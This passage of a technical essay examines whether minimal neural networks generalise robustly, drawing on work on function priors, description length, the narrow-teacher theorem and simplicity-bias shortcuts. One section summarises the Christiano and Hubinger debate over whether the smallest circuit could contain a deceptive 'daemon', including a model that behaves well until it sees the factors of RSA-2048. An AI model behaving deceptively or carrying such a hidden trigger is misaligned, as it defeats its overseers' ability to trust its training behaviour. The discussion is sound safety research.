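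Minimal size does reduce how much data it takes to identify the rule. Return to the two-unit network with biases and add just two training examples, at x = 3 and x = −3. They rule out every wrong fit with c below 3, so any network that fits is correct on the whole range from −3 to 3. With one spare unit, the same data no longer suffice:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(2 − x) − ReLU(1 − x) − 3

matches |x| on all of [−1, 1] and at both new points, but gives 1 at x = 2.

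So a perfect fit guarantees robustness when the architecture allows few enough functions and the training data are rich enough to exclude all the wrong ones. Using the minimum number of units helps limit the functions but doesn't ensure that there are few enough, and it doesn't make the data richer. If the training data contain every input that matters, as with the 512 patches in the Game of Life, any network that fits them perfectly is correct, whatever its size.

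### Very small trained networks

In many tasks, the labels only name a category, so they constrain a network less than exact numbers do. A network can fit all the training examples even if its boundary between categories is slightly out of place. *AlgZoo*, the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, shows how close such networks come to the exact rule. The networks it describes in most detail are recurrent ReLU networks without biases, which read a sequence of numbers and give the position of the second largest.

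| Numbers in the sequence | Hidden units | Weights | Accuracy after training | Accuracy of a hand-built network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | 99%, with 22 hidden units |

The smallest network has two hidden units, the minimum for its task, because a single unit would output zero for half of all possible first numbers and the network couldn't tell them apart. In the hand-built version, the two units' final values are ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the same pair that solves XOR. The trained network makes about one error in 13,000. ARC traced these errors to two coefficients that should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,000, which slightly tilts the boundary between the two answers.

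How much this matters depends on how the inputs change. Because the network has no biases, multiplying both numbers by a million leaves its accuracy unchanged. But if most inputs were near ties, with the two numbers less than one part in 2,000 apart, the network would give the same answer to nearly all such pairs of positive numbers and be wrong about half the time. Its error rate is only one in 13,000 because near ties are rare among the test inputs, which ARC drew from a standard normal distribution.

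The 432-weight network seems to use a recognisable method, but much of what it does remains unexplained. ARC found that five of its 16 hidden units track quantities such as the largest number so far, or the largest with one position left out. These maxima never fall below zero, so if all ten numbers are negative, each maximum is zero and the five units carry no information except the last number. When the numbers come from a bell curve centred on zero, this happens in one of every 1,024 sequences on average, so it hardly affects the measured accuracy. If the network were given only all-negative sequences, it would have to rely on the other 11 units, and ARC reports no test of this kind.

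None of these trained networks is exactly right, although the smallest could have been. It is unclear whether the largest, with 16 units, could compute the rule, since even the hand-built network with 22 units isn't exact. The 16-unit network's 4.7% error may come partly from its size and partly from training. Each accuracy is for a single network, so it doesn't show how often training at that size comes this close.

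### Starting from the right answer

A trained network may miss the exact rule because training never reached it, or because the training objective favors a different solution. To distinguish these explanations, Abudy and colleagues started with "golden" networks, which are exactly right, trained them further and checked whether they stayed right. They used this test because, as Abudy (2025) explains in *Minimum Description Length for Regularization and Generalization in Neural Networks*, a good training objective should preserve a correct solution or improve on it.

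Their networks were free-form recurrent networks rather than MLPs. Any unit could connect to any other, and each could have its own activation function. For the harder tasks, some units multiplied their inputs or computed remainders. The networks had to predict the next symbol in strings from six artificial languages. Since several symbols can be possible at a given point, a golden network has to assign each one its true probability.

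Abudy and colleagues compared four objectives. The first only rewards fitting the training data. The L1 and L2 objectives add a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights or of the squared weights. The description-length objective minimises

|H| + |D:H|,

where |H| is the network's description length and |D:H| is the number of bits needed to encode the training data using its predictions. Gradient descent can't minimise |H|, which jumps as the weights change, so they used a genetic algorithm that makes random changes to networks and keeps those with better scores.

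The table shows how much worse, in percent, the final network's test score was than the best possible score. In each cell, the first number comes from a search that could change both the architecture and the weights, and the second from one that could change only the weights. A dagger marks a network that gave zero probability to a symbol that then occurred. Its true score is infinitely bad, so the zeros were replaced with a tiny probability.

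| Language | Fit only | L1 | L2 | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some a's, then as many b's | 13.0† / 0.2 | 0.2† / 0.2 | 11.4† / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.1 |
| The same, then as many c's | 0.6 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 3.2† / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Matched brackets, one kind | 15.1† / 1.3 | 7.5† / 1.1 | 10.7† / 1.2 | 0.1 / 0.1 |
| Matched brackets, two kinds | 12.5† / 19.5† | 16.1† / 2.8† | 21.3† / 11.2† | 2.0 / 0.0 |
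| Nested addition formulas | 7.0† / 21.3† | 1.0† / 0.4† | 1.4† / 5.1† | −0.4 / 0.1 |
| A tiny fragment of English | 39.4† / 38.4† | 12.6† / 12.7† | 21.0† / 39.3† | 2.0† / 0.8 |

Only the description-length objective kept the networks close to correct on all six languages. The other three objectives usually moved them away from the correct solution, because a finite sample of strings never has exactly the frequencies of the language, and a network can always fit the sample a little better by learning those chance differences. The correct network is therefore not the best fit, unlike in the |x| example, where the labels were exact and the correct rule at least tied for the best fit.

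The first three rows also contain some support for minimal networks. Their golden networks are nearly minimal in description length, since the search shortened them by at most two bits. When the search could add units, seven of the nine results without the description-length objective had an infinitely bad true score. When it had to keep the nearly minimal architecture, none did and no gap exceeded 1.3%. In the last three rows, where the golden networks were further from minimal, fixing the architecture sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fixing the architecture, because those searches started only from copies of the golden network, while the others started from one copy among random networks. Each number also comes from a single run.

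The description-length objective can also fail by making the network too short. For two kinds of brackets, the search with a fixed architecture found a 490-bit network that matched the golden network's scores. The freer search found a 327-bit network that was slightly wrong. This network was 163 bits shorter and needed only about 9 more bits to encode the training data, so it scored better on the objective. The correct network would win only with about 19 times as much training data. Minimizing description length selects the correct rule only if there are enough data for a wrong network's errors to add more bits than its smaller size saves.

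For three languages, Abudy and colleagues also trained golden networks by gradient descent. Without a penalty, the gaps grew by only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. The weights barely moved, but they lost their simple values, so writing them down took 20 to 33 times as many bits. For one kind of brackets, the gap rose from 0.8% to 5.0% with an L1 penalty and 4.4% with an L2 penalty, though this version of the golden network was not quite exact to begin with. They tried only one penalty strength, and a weaker penalty might have done less harm.

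Penalties on weight size don't always work against the correct rule. For |x| with two units and biases, a light L2 penalty would favour the correct rule, because the correct solution has a sum of squared weights as low as 4, while every wrong exact fit has a sum of at least 7.8.

These scores are weak evidence of how the networks would perform under distribution shift. For the first two languages, the tests included strings with up to 1,000 more repetitions than any in training, but weighted each string by its true probability. Strings with more than 20 a's have a combined probability below 0.1%, so a network could fail on many of them without much effect on its score. For the bracket languages, the test strings had at most 10 symbols, while training strings could have 200. Because the searches started from a golden network, the results also don't measure how often a search would find the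 rule from scratch. The method requires a lot of computation, since each genetic search ran on 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours.

### Can the smallest circuit misbehave?

AI safety researchers have debated a more abstract version of this question, about Boolean circuits instead of trained networks. A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates such as AND and NOT, and its size is the number of gates. Christiano (2018), in *Open question*, asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could contain what he called a daemon, a program with its own goals that makes good predictions only while they serve those goals. Such a program could do well throughout training and then fail when conditions change.

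Christiano suspected, without proof, that the smallest circuit would be safe. If part of a circuit computes whether to predict well, and the answer in training is always yes, a smaller circuit could omit that reasoning and simply predict. One obstacle to a proof is that the unwanted reasoning could be so entangled with the useful computation that no efficient procedure could remove it.

His intuition closely resembles the case for minimal networks, and the |x| example shows where it can fail. The intuition assumes that the part of a network that causes the failure is separate from the part that fits the training data. In ReLU(1.5 − x) − 1.5 + 2·ReLU(x), the unit that causes the error at x = 3 is also needed to fit the training data.

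Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argued that the smallest circuit can misbehave for a similar reason. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take a large set of varied tasks, such as "classify this image according to these training examples". For a few tasks, a table of answers might be the smallest solution. But the table grows with every task, while a learning algorithm stays the same size, so for enough tasks the smallest circuit contains a learning algorithm.
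2. For each task, that algorithm finds some policy (a rule for choosing actions) and runs it. The whole circuit is as small as possible, but nothing makes it look for policies that are themselves small.
3. Suppose that on one task in the set, the policy it finds behaves deceptively, which for Hubinger means that it generalises in a way that produces a malign failure.
4. Combine all the tasks into a single task that begins by picking one of them at random. A circuit's score on the combined task is its average score over the set, so the smallest circuit that reaches a given score is the same one as before, and it still misbehaves on the bad task.

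The proof only requires the circuit to do well on average, so the circuit can still fail on one task. One commenter noted that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive" or the assumption that the circuit learns. It works for any property that the smallest circuit has on at least one task. The argument therefore depends mostly on steps 1 and 3, which Hubinger presents as plausible but does not prove.

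Another commenter objected to step 1, arguing that if minimising size removes unnecessary deception, it should also remove unnecessary learning and replace it with whatever the learning would have found. Hubinger replied that this replacement can't work for a large enough set of tasks. For example, to find the minimum of any convex (bowl-shaped) function, a general method such as gradient descent should be smaller than a table of answers. The commenter agreed about the table but still expected good problem-specific heuristics to beat learning. Neither side had an example of an actual minimal circuit, and Hubinger cautions that the result doesn't apply straightforwardly to real machine learning systems.

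A third commenter defended large networks, arguing that one with far more units than it needs should generalise perfectly if it is properly regularised and trained on enough data. Hubinger answered that for any training set, some model fits it perfectly and still fails catastrophically elsewhere. His example is a model that behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a huge number published as a factoring challenge. The commenter then limited the claim to inputs from the training distribution. The hidden trigger works like the silent third unit in the |x| example. Checking for the factors takes extra gates, so the trigger is a danger for networks with spare capacity, and Hubinger's case against minimal circuits still depends on steps 1 and 3.

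## What do simplicity-bias arguments predict about network size?

The commenter who defended large networks against Hubinger expressed a version of a common view. A large network can represent countless wrong rules that fit the training data, but on this view training rarely finds them, because most are complicated and networks are biased towards simple functions. If that is right, extra units can enlarge the set of possible functions without making a robust solution much less likely. To make the view precise, researchers usually start by asking which functions random weights produce, before they consider training.

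### Functions from random weights

The function prior P(f) is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes the function f. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, estimated it for MLPs with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one yes-or-no output. These inputs have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so each function is a list of 128 yes-or-no answers, and there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions. They drew up to ten billion sets of weights and counted how often each function appeared.

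If all functions were equally likely, the same one would almost certainly never have appeared twice. In fact, the r-th most common function had a probability of roughly 1/(89r), or about 1.1% for the most common. Extrapolating this pattern, Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. The common functions were all simple, in line with a bound from algorithmic information theory:

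P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

K(f) estimates the length of the shortest description of f's list of answers, while a and b depend on the architecture but not on f. No algorithm can compute the true shortest length, so K(f) uses a measure from data compression that counts how many new patterns appear as one reads through the list. If a = 1, each extra bit of K(f) halves the maximum probability.

The number of weights affects the bound only through a and b, which Valle Pérez and colleagues argue are tightly constrained. They therefore expected P(f) to change little as a network grows, once it is large enough to express every function. This argument doesn't cover minimal networks, which are usually too small to express most functions.

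A random network is less likely to compute any particular complex function than a simple one, but there are far more complex functions, since the number with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) found in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* that these two effects nearly cancelled in ten-layer tanh networks with modest starting weights, so a random network was about equally likely to have any complexity. With much larger starting weights, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but most random networks computed complex ones. They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until they made no errors. The networks with larger starting weights, which had the weaker simplicity bias, did much worse on the other 64 inputs when the correct rule was simple. A simplicity bias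 therefore helps only if it is strong enough to offset the growing number of complex functions.

Mingard and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles a comparison between minimal and larger networks, in which they discarded every function above a set complexity limit. When the limit was below the complexity of the correct rule, the learners usually couldn't fit the training data. Error on new inputs was lowest when the limit exactly matched the rule's complexity. Raising the limit further steadily worsened the results of a learner that chose at random among all fitting functions, but it barely affected the network with a strong simplicity bias. However, the experiment limited the complexity of functions, and a limit on the number of units may exclude different ones.

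Results for networks with random weights apply to trained networks only if gradient descent reaches each function that fits the training data roughly in proportion to its probability under random weights. Mingard and colleagues found that this held approximately in their Boolean task.

### Simple functions can be improbable

The bound limits how probable complex functions can be, but it doesn't guarantee that simple ones are probable. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (Alaskandarani and Dingle, 2022) examines four systems that turn random inputs into patterns, including a simple computing machine and a model of how RNA folds. All four produced many patterns that were simple but very rare. For the computing machine, picking the simpler of two patterns correctly identified the more probable one 79% of the time when the patterns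 came from running the machine on random inputs, but only 63% of the time when they were drawn evenly from all possible patterns. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The first figure is higher because a random draw rarely produces one of the exceptions. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) proves that although many patterns may lie far below the bound, their combined probability falls exponentially with their distance from it. This gives some assurance about what a random network will compute, but less about whether it will compute the correct rule. That rule was not chosen by drawing random weights, so it may be one of the simple functions that the architecture rarely produces.

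A chapter of Mingard's 2025 thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, studies a toy network whose first-layer weights are −1, 0 or 1. Each hidden unit detects one combination of conditions, such as "x₁ is on and x₃ is off", and the network outputs "yes" if any unit detects its combination (or "no", if a global switch reverses the answers). A function's complexity is the smallest total number of conditions the hidden units need to compute it. Parity on seven inputs, for example, has a complexity of 448 because it needs 64 units with seven conditions each, but an ordinary MLP can compute it with seven hidden units.

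Mingard trained networks with 128 hidden units, twice as many as any function of seven inputs requires, using a random search that approximates sampling from the prior restricted to networks that fit the training data. The networks eventually learned parity on up to four inputs, but on six or seven they never did better than chance. For seven-input parity, more training data made the answers on new inputs worse. When Mingard added a penalty on non-zero weights, the overparameterised network learned four-input parity with exactly the eight combinations that the shortest solution needs.

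In this model, width strengthens the bias because every unit with a non-zero incoming weight affects the output. A unit's seven incoming weights have 3⁷ = 2,187 possible settings. If the rule is "x₁ is on", 730 of these settings are harmless for an extra unit (the 729 that require x₁ to be on and the one with only zeros). If the rule is seven-input parity, only 65 are. Once the necessary units are in place, each extra unit therefore makes the first rule about three times less likely and parity about 34 times less likely. In an ordinary MLP, the output weights can also vary, which makes extra units much easier to ignore.

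### What a spare unit costs

Suppose every weight has Q possible values, one of which is zero, and all are equally likely. A spare unit with 100 incoming weights and one output weight has Q¹⁰¹ possible settings. A wide network can compute a simple function without all these weights taking exact values, because if the output weight is zero, the unit has no effect and its incoming weights can take any values. Requiring the output weight to be zero reduces the probability of getting the function by a factor of Q, however many inputs the unit has.

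The network ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) solves XOR without biases, using six weights that are each −1 or 1. If each weight can be −1, 0 or 1, then Q = 3 and there are 3⁶ = 729 possible networks of this size, few enough to check them all. The table shows how many compute |x₁ − x₂| for all real inputs.

| Hidden units | Possible networks | Compute the absolute difference | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
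| 2 | 729 | 2 | 0.27% |
| 3 | 19,683 | 66 | 0.34% |
| 4 | 531,441 | 1,620 | 0.30% |

With two hidden units, the networks that compute the function differ only in which unit has which role. With three, two units compute the function and the third must add nothing to the output. The third unit has 27 possible settings, and it adds nothing in 11 of them: nine with a zero output weight, and two with a non-zero output weight but all input weights zero. There are six ways to assign the three roles, so 6 × 11 = 66 networks compute the function. With four hidden units, the count also includes networks in which units cancel each other out.

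Each spare hidden unit multiplies the number of possible networks by 27, but the share that compute the correct function hardly changes. With ten hidden units, there are 200 trillion possible networks, and at least 0.009% of them still compute the correct function.

### The narrow-teacher theorem

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, turned this counting argument into a theorem about learning. Their learner uses guess and check: it draws random networks until one fits the training data perfectly. A teacher network generates the yes-or-no labels. Let p be the probability that a random student computes exactly the same function as the teacher. They proved that if the number of training examples N exceeds

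(ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε,

then with probability at least 1 − δ the student's error rate on new examples from the same distribution is below ε. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. It takes about 1/p guesses on average to draw a network equivalent to the teacher. That network always fits the data, so the learner normally stops by then and chooses among at most about 1/p candidates.
2. A candidate with an error rate of at least ε fits all N examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^N, which is less than e^(−εN).
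3. The probability that any such candidate fits is therefore at most about e^(−εN)/p, which is small once N is well above ln(1/p)/ε.

The remaining step is to show that p isn't too small, and this is where the cheap spare units come in. For networks with one hidden layer and no biases, let n be the number of inputs, h the teacher's hidden units and m the student's. The student computes the teacher's function if h of its units copy the teacher's and the others have zero output weights. That fixes nh incoming weights and m output weights, so

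p ≥ Q^−(nh + m).

The table covers a case with 20 inputs, a teacher with five hidden units, 16 possible values per weight, and ε = δ = 5%. It compares the number of examples the theorem requires with the number required by an older argument that counts every weight in the student.

| Student's hidden units | Weights | Examples, by the theorem | Examples, counting every weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 105 | 6,000 | 5,900 |
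| 100 | 2,100 | 11,300 | 116,500 |
| 1,000 | 21,000 | 61,200 | 1,164,500 |

A student 20 times as wide as the teacher needs less than twice as many examples. Still, the requirement is lowest at minimal width and grows with every spare unit. The theorem supports the claim that width does limited harm to networks that fit, and gives no reason to expect a benefit. (It only gives a sufficient number of examples, so it doesn't prove that wider students do worse either.)

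In deeper networks, canceling a spare unit's effect requires one zero weight for each teacher unit in the next layer. If each unit also has an adjustable scale, and the activation function is zero at zero, as ReLU and tanh are, then setting the spare unit's scale and bias to zero makes its output zero. The unit then adds only two factors of Q.

No one knows whether a narrow teacher exists in practice. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated that their bound would account for the 25% error of ResNet-50, a large convolutional image classifier, if a network about a twentieth as wide could label the images perfectly. That network would have about 159,000 weights. They couldn't check whether one exists, partly because networks without spare units are so hard to train.

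### The theorem under distribution shift

The theorem only covers test examples from the training distribution. Its proof rules out wrong candidates because they would probably have made a mistake on some training example. It can't rule out a candidate that is wrong only on inputs that never occur in training, no matter how many examples there are.

Suppose a guess-and-check learner is given only the four rows of the XOR table and accepts any network that outputs exactly 0, 1, 1 and 0. The shifted inputs are all pairs of real numbers, and the correct output for each pair is the absolute difference between its two numbers.

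| Hidden units | Networks that fit the table | Of these, correct everywhere | Robust given that it fits | Robust, per draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 0.27% |
| 3 | 102 | 66 | 65% | 0.34% |
| 4 | 3,588 | 1,620 | 45% | 0.30% |

With three units, the extra networks that fit have a spare unit such as ReLU(−x₁), which outputs zero when x₁ is 0 or 1 but a positive number when x₁ is negative. All the networks in the table are correct for non-negative inputs, so networks of every size would handle a shift to larger positive numbers equally well. But if negative inputs are included, spare units make a fitting network less likely to be robust.

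A single draw is still slightly more likely to be robust when the network has three or four hidden units than when it has two, because more of the larger networks fit. If the learner can keep drawing until it finds a fit, the two-unit network is the better choice. Gradient descent would weight the fitting networks differently, so these percentages aren't predictions for ordinary training.

### When width makes guessing useless

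The narrow-teacher guarantee also becomes weak on ordinary test data when there are enough spare units, because the number of examples it requires grows with width. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that in one setting, random fits become useless as width grows. The task is to reconstruct a matrix (a grid of numbers) from incomplete measurements, given that the true matrix has low rank. In a rank-one matrix, for instance, every row is a multiple of a single row, so if the first row is (1, 2) and the second starts with 3, the missing number must be 6.

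The learned matrix is a product of weight matrices, with or without an activation function between them. Depth is the number of weight matrices, and width is the size of the inner dimensions. With two matrices, no activation function and a width of one, the product has rank at most one, so any exact fit to the three known numbers puts 6 in the last place. Alexander and colleagues studied only networks wide enough to represent a matrix of any rank, and these networks can fit the same three numbers with any value in the last place.

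Their first theorem covers activations for which σ(−z) = −σ(z), such as tanh or no activation. As width tends to infinity with the measurements fixed, guess and check becomes no better than drawing one random network and ignoring the data, because the entries of a very wide random product behave like independent random numbers. Knowing that three entries are 1, 2 and 3 gives no information about the fourth.

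In their second theorem, depth has the opposite effect. The product of many random matrices is close to rank one. If the true matrix has rank one, the probability that a guess that fits the measurements is badly wrong shrinks at least as fast as 1/depth. The theorem requires networks with rescaled weights and no activation functions, and measurements that preserve the size of low-rank matrices.

Alexander and colleagues ran experiments on 5 × 5 matrices of rank one with 15 measurements. Random networks that fit the measurements did worse as width increased and better as depth increased. Gradient descent from small starting weights did well at every width they tried, with no activation or with tanh. They measured errors in directions that the training measurements didn't cover, which is a stricter test than using new examples from the same distribution. Neither theorem covers ReLU, and they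 tried to include it in the experiments but couldn't because random ReLU networks almost never fit the measurements.

The two theories are compatible. Buzaglo and colleagues ask how much data is enough for a given width, whereas Alexander and colleagues fix the data and let the width grow without limit. They also assume different weight distributions. A weight drawn from a bell curve is never exactly zero, so spare units are never completely inactive.

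Experiments on more ordinary networks have produced conflicting results. In 2023, Chiang and colleagues reported that guess and check generalised about as well as gradient descent and improved with width. Peleg and Hein, in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), changed how the two methods were compared and found that width helped gradient descent but made little difference to guess and check. Depth hurt both methods, the reverse of what happens with matrices, though they caution against generalising this result. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), suggest that the amount of data explains some of the conflict. They found that the advantage of gradient learning over random sampling in networks with binary weights generally shrank as the training set grew.

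If Peleg and Hein are right, width helps mainly because of how gradient descent uses the extra units. The function prior alone would then be a poor guide to how a wide trained network compares with a minimal one.

### Which kind of simplicity?

Simplicity-bias arguments use several measures of simplicity, which can rank the same functions differently. Parity, for example, has a short description ("is the number of ones odd?"), but it depends on every input, and changing any one of them flips the answer. The table lists what each measure suggests about network size and shape. Most entries follow from counting or from the special cases above, so they are expectations rather than results for trained MLPs in general.

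| A solution is simple if it… | Minimal network | Wide network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| has a short description | Few weights, though each may need many digits | Small change, since spare units are cheap to silence | Shortens some rules, such as parity built from XOR blocks |
| has low frequency (its output varies slowly) | Few ReLU units allow few bends | Allows more bends, so any preference must come from the prior or training | Can multiply the number of bends from layer to layer |
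| has low rank | A narrow layer limits the rank | No preference in very wide random fits, but often one in gradient descent | Random products approach rank one |
| uses few inputs | No automatic preference | Favours such rules if they also need fewer units | No general prediction |
| tolerates internal errors | Little redundancy | Spare units add ways to fit | No general prediction |

A minimal network has no automatic preference for few inputs because ignoring an input requires a weight of zero, and zero is no more likely than any other value. In a wide network, a rule that needs fewer units has an advantage because the incoming weights of the units it doesn't use can take any value. A rule that uses fewer inputs but just as many units has no such advantage.

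Tolerance to internal errors is a property of the weights rather than the function, and researchers often measure it with the learning coefficient λ. As the allowed increase in error, ε, shrinks towards zero, the volume of weight settings within that limit shrinks roughly as ε^λ. In a model where every weight matters independently, each weight adds 1/2 to λ. But when a spare unit's incoming weights w and output weight v are near zero, it adds an error of about v²‖w‖², which is small if either v or w is small. With two or more incoming weights, the unit therefore adds at most 1/2 to λ, the same as a single ordinary weight. This is the continuous-weight equivalent of one factor of Q.

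*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) connects this measure to description length. It proves that a network can encode a large data set with an overhead that depends on the learning coefficient instead of the number of weights. A large network can therefore be simple by this measure, although the result doesn't show that gradient descent will find its simplest solution.

*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proves that at infinite width, adding ReLU layers strengthens the bias towards functions that give the same answer to most inputs. The function prior therefore predicts that extra depth should help when the correct answer is nearly always "no", but hurt on parity, where the answer is "yes" for exactly half of all inputs.

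*Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022) finds a bias in gradient descent on Boolean tasks that resembles the preference for low frequency. If inputs are coded as −1 and +1, any Boolean function is a sum of products of inputs, and the degree of a product is the number of inputs in it. Some networks learn low-degree products first, though others, such as MLP-Mixers (an image architecture built from MLPs), seem to do so less consistently. If x₁ is always +1 in training, x₂ and x₁x₂ fit the data equally well, and a network with this bias will learn x₂, whether or not it is the correct rule.

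## Is the simplest rule that fits the data the robust one?

When x₁ is +1 in every training example, x₂ and x₁x₂ ("the signs agree") are only two of the four rules that fit equally well, because the data leave the answers at x₁ = −1 open:

| Rule for answering "yes" | Answer at x₁ = −1, x₂ = −1 | Answer at x₁ = −1, x₂ = +1 | Hidden ReLU units needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ is +1 | no | yes | 1 |
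| Both inputs are +1 | no | no | 1 |
| x₂ is +1 or x₁ is −1 | yes | yes | 1 |
| The signs agree | yes | no | 2 |

If the correct rule is that the signs agree, a network with one hidden unit cannot be robust. It can still fit the training data with one of the three shortcut rules, so the training error doesn't reveal the problem. The smallest network that can produce the correct rule has two hidden units, but two units can also produce any of the shortcuts.

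If the correct rule is instead "x₂ is +1", the minimal network has one unit. It can't represent the sign rule, but it can represent the other two wrong rules, so the minimal network may still learn a shortcut, as it can with |x|.

A small network, or a preference for simple functions, therefore protects only against shortcuts that are more complex than the robust rule. If the two are equally simple, other factors determine which one the network learns. If the shortcut is simpler, a preference for simplicity favours it, and a network just large enough for the shortcut can't represent the robust rule.

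### When the shortcut is simpler

A network can tell swans from bears in most pictures by colour alone, failing only on polar bears. Recognising the animals by shape also works for polar bears but takes a more complicated function. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to motivate experiments on which features networks rely on.

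Their main data set had 50 features, each of which determined the label on its own. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces its decision boundary needs. The simplest feature needed one piece, because its values ran from 0.1 to 1 in one class and from −1 to −0.1 in the other. Each of the other 49 needed four, because the classes alternated over five bands. Ranking the features by the number of hidden units they need gives the same order, since one ReLU unit is enough for one piece but four pieces need at least three units.

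After training the networks, Shah and colleagues scrambled a feature by replacing its value in each test example with its value from another example chosen at random. They scored the networks by AUC, which measures how well a network's outputs separate the two classes (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance).

| Training data | Networks | AUC, simple feature scrambled | AUC, all complex features scrambled |
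|---|---|---|---|
| One one-cut feature, 49 with five bands | MLPs, convolutional and recurrent networks | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| One five-band feature, 49 with seven bands | The same kinds | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| A handwritten 0 or 1 above a photo of a car or truck | Four large convolutional networks | 0.50–0.53 | 1.00 |

The networks used only the simplest feature. When Shah and colleagues removed it, the same networks reached 100% accuracy with the same amount of data, so they could have learned the complex features. An MLP with 2,000 hidden units ignored the complex features even when there were 249 of them. The result was the same with four activation functions, three training algorithms and light dropout.

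These networks are perfectly robust if the complex features stop predicting the label, but they become useless if the simple feature stops predicting it. The MLPs had at least 100 units per hidden layer, so the experiments don't include minimal networks. Still, the unit counts give little reason to expect a minimal network to do better, because three units are enough for one five-band feature but could use the one-cut feature instead.

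In another experiment, Shah and colleagues made the simple feature unreliable, so it could predict at most 95% of labels while each complex feature still predicted all of them. MLPs with 100 to 300 units per layer reached 94% to 95% accuracy on test data, which fell to 50% when the simple feature was scrambled. Tuning the learning rate and three other settings didn't change this. Training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, which is more than the simple feature can account for, so the networks must have used their spare capacity to memorise many of the exceptions instead of replacing the simple feature with a complex one.

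### Why gradient descent picks the simple feature

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result for an MLP with one hidden layer of ReLU units. In their simplified data, the first input x₁ equals the label y, which is +1 or −1. The second input x₂ is 0 when y = −1, and either +1 or −1 with equal probability when y = +1. The other inputs are noise. After a fixed number of training steps, the network is almost always right, and its weights on x₁ are roughly √d times as large as those on x₂, where d is the number of inputs.

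The start of training explains why. The gradient on a weight depends on how the input correlates with the label over the examples for which the unit is active. The product x₁y is always 1, while x₂y averages zero because its positive and negative values cancel. A unit active mainly for one sign of x₂ could prevent this cancellation, but with many noisy inputs, a random unit's activity hardly depends on x₂. The weights on x₁ therefore grow first, and once they classify the examples correctly, little error is left to make the other weights grow.

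Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, extended the proof to a much broader family of data sets. One input separates the classes with a single cut, and any number of others separate them only with a more complicated boundary. The inputs must be independent of one another within each class. Morwani and colleagues studied an infinitely wide ReLU network under rich training, in which the hidden features change substantially. If training converges, along with some technical conditions, the final network computes a multiple of

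ReLU(1 + γx₁) − ReLU(1 − γx₁),

where γ is the smallest distance between x₁ and zero in the data, and must be at least 1. An infinitely wide network therefore ends up with a function that two hidden units could compute, and it ignores every input except the simplest. In this setting, simplicity bias reduces the network almost to the minimal one, but to the minimal one for the shortcut if x₁ is the input that becomes unreliable.

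For lazy training, in which the hidden features barely move, Morwani and colleagues proved a similar result for one special data set. They also tested whether networks trained on real images depend on only a few directions in their input. They froze a large pretrained convolutional network and trained an MLP with 100 hidden units on its 2,048 outputs. On one task, telling waterbirds from landbirds, the MLP reached 91.9% accuracy under rich training. When they kept three directions of an image's features and replaced the rest with another image's, accuracy fell only to 91.5%. When they replaced only those three, it fell to 62.5%. The remaining directions still contained enough information to train an accurate second network. These results show that the MLP relied on very little of its input, but not that it used a shortcut, since the three directions could describe the bird or the background.

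### How much data it takes to abandon a shortcut

If the shortcut makes some mistakes on the training data, more data may eventually favour the robust rule. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose that a network chooses between rules as an ideal data compressor would, by minimising the same kind of total as the description-length objective of Abudy and colleagues. For N training examples, the total cost of a rule p is

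L(p) + N × (average number of bits per label, given p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule. A rule that is always right needs no further bits for the labels. A rule with an error rate e needs

H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits per label, because the compressor also has to record where the rule is wrong.

For example, suppose that a shortcut takes 10 bits to describe and is wrong on 5% of the training examples, while the robust rule takes 40 bits and is always right. The shortcut saves 30 bits on the description but costs H(0.05) ≈ 0.286 bits per label, so it loses its advantage after 30/0.286 ≈ 105 examples. The required number depends heavily on the shortcut's error rate:

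| Training examples the shortcut gets wrong | Examples needed before the robust rule is cheaper |
|---|---|
| 25% | 37 |
| 5% | 105 |
| 1% | 372 |
| 0.1% | 2,630 |
| None | No number is enough |

If a shortcut makes no errors on the training data, collecting more data of the same kind will not rule it out. Adding a few examples on which the shortcut fails helps more than adding many on which it works.

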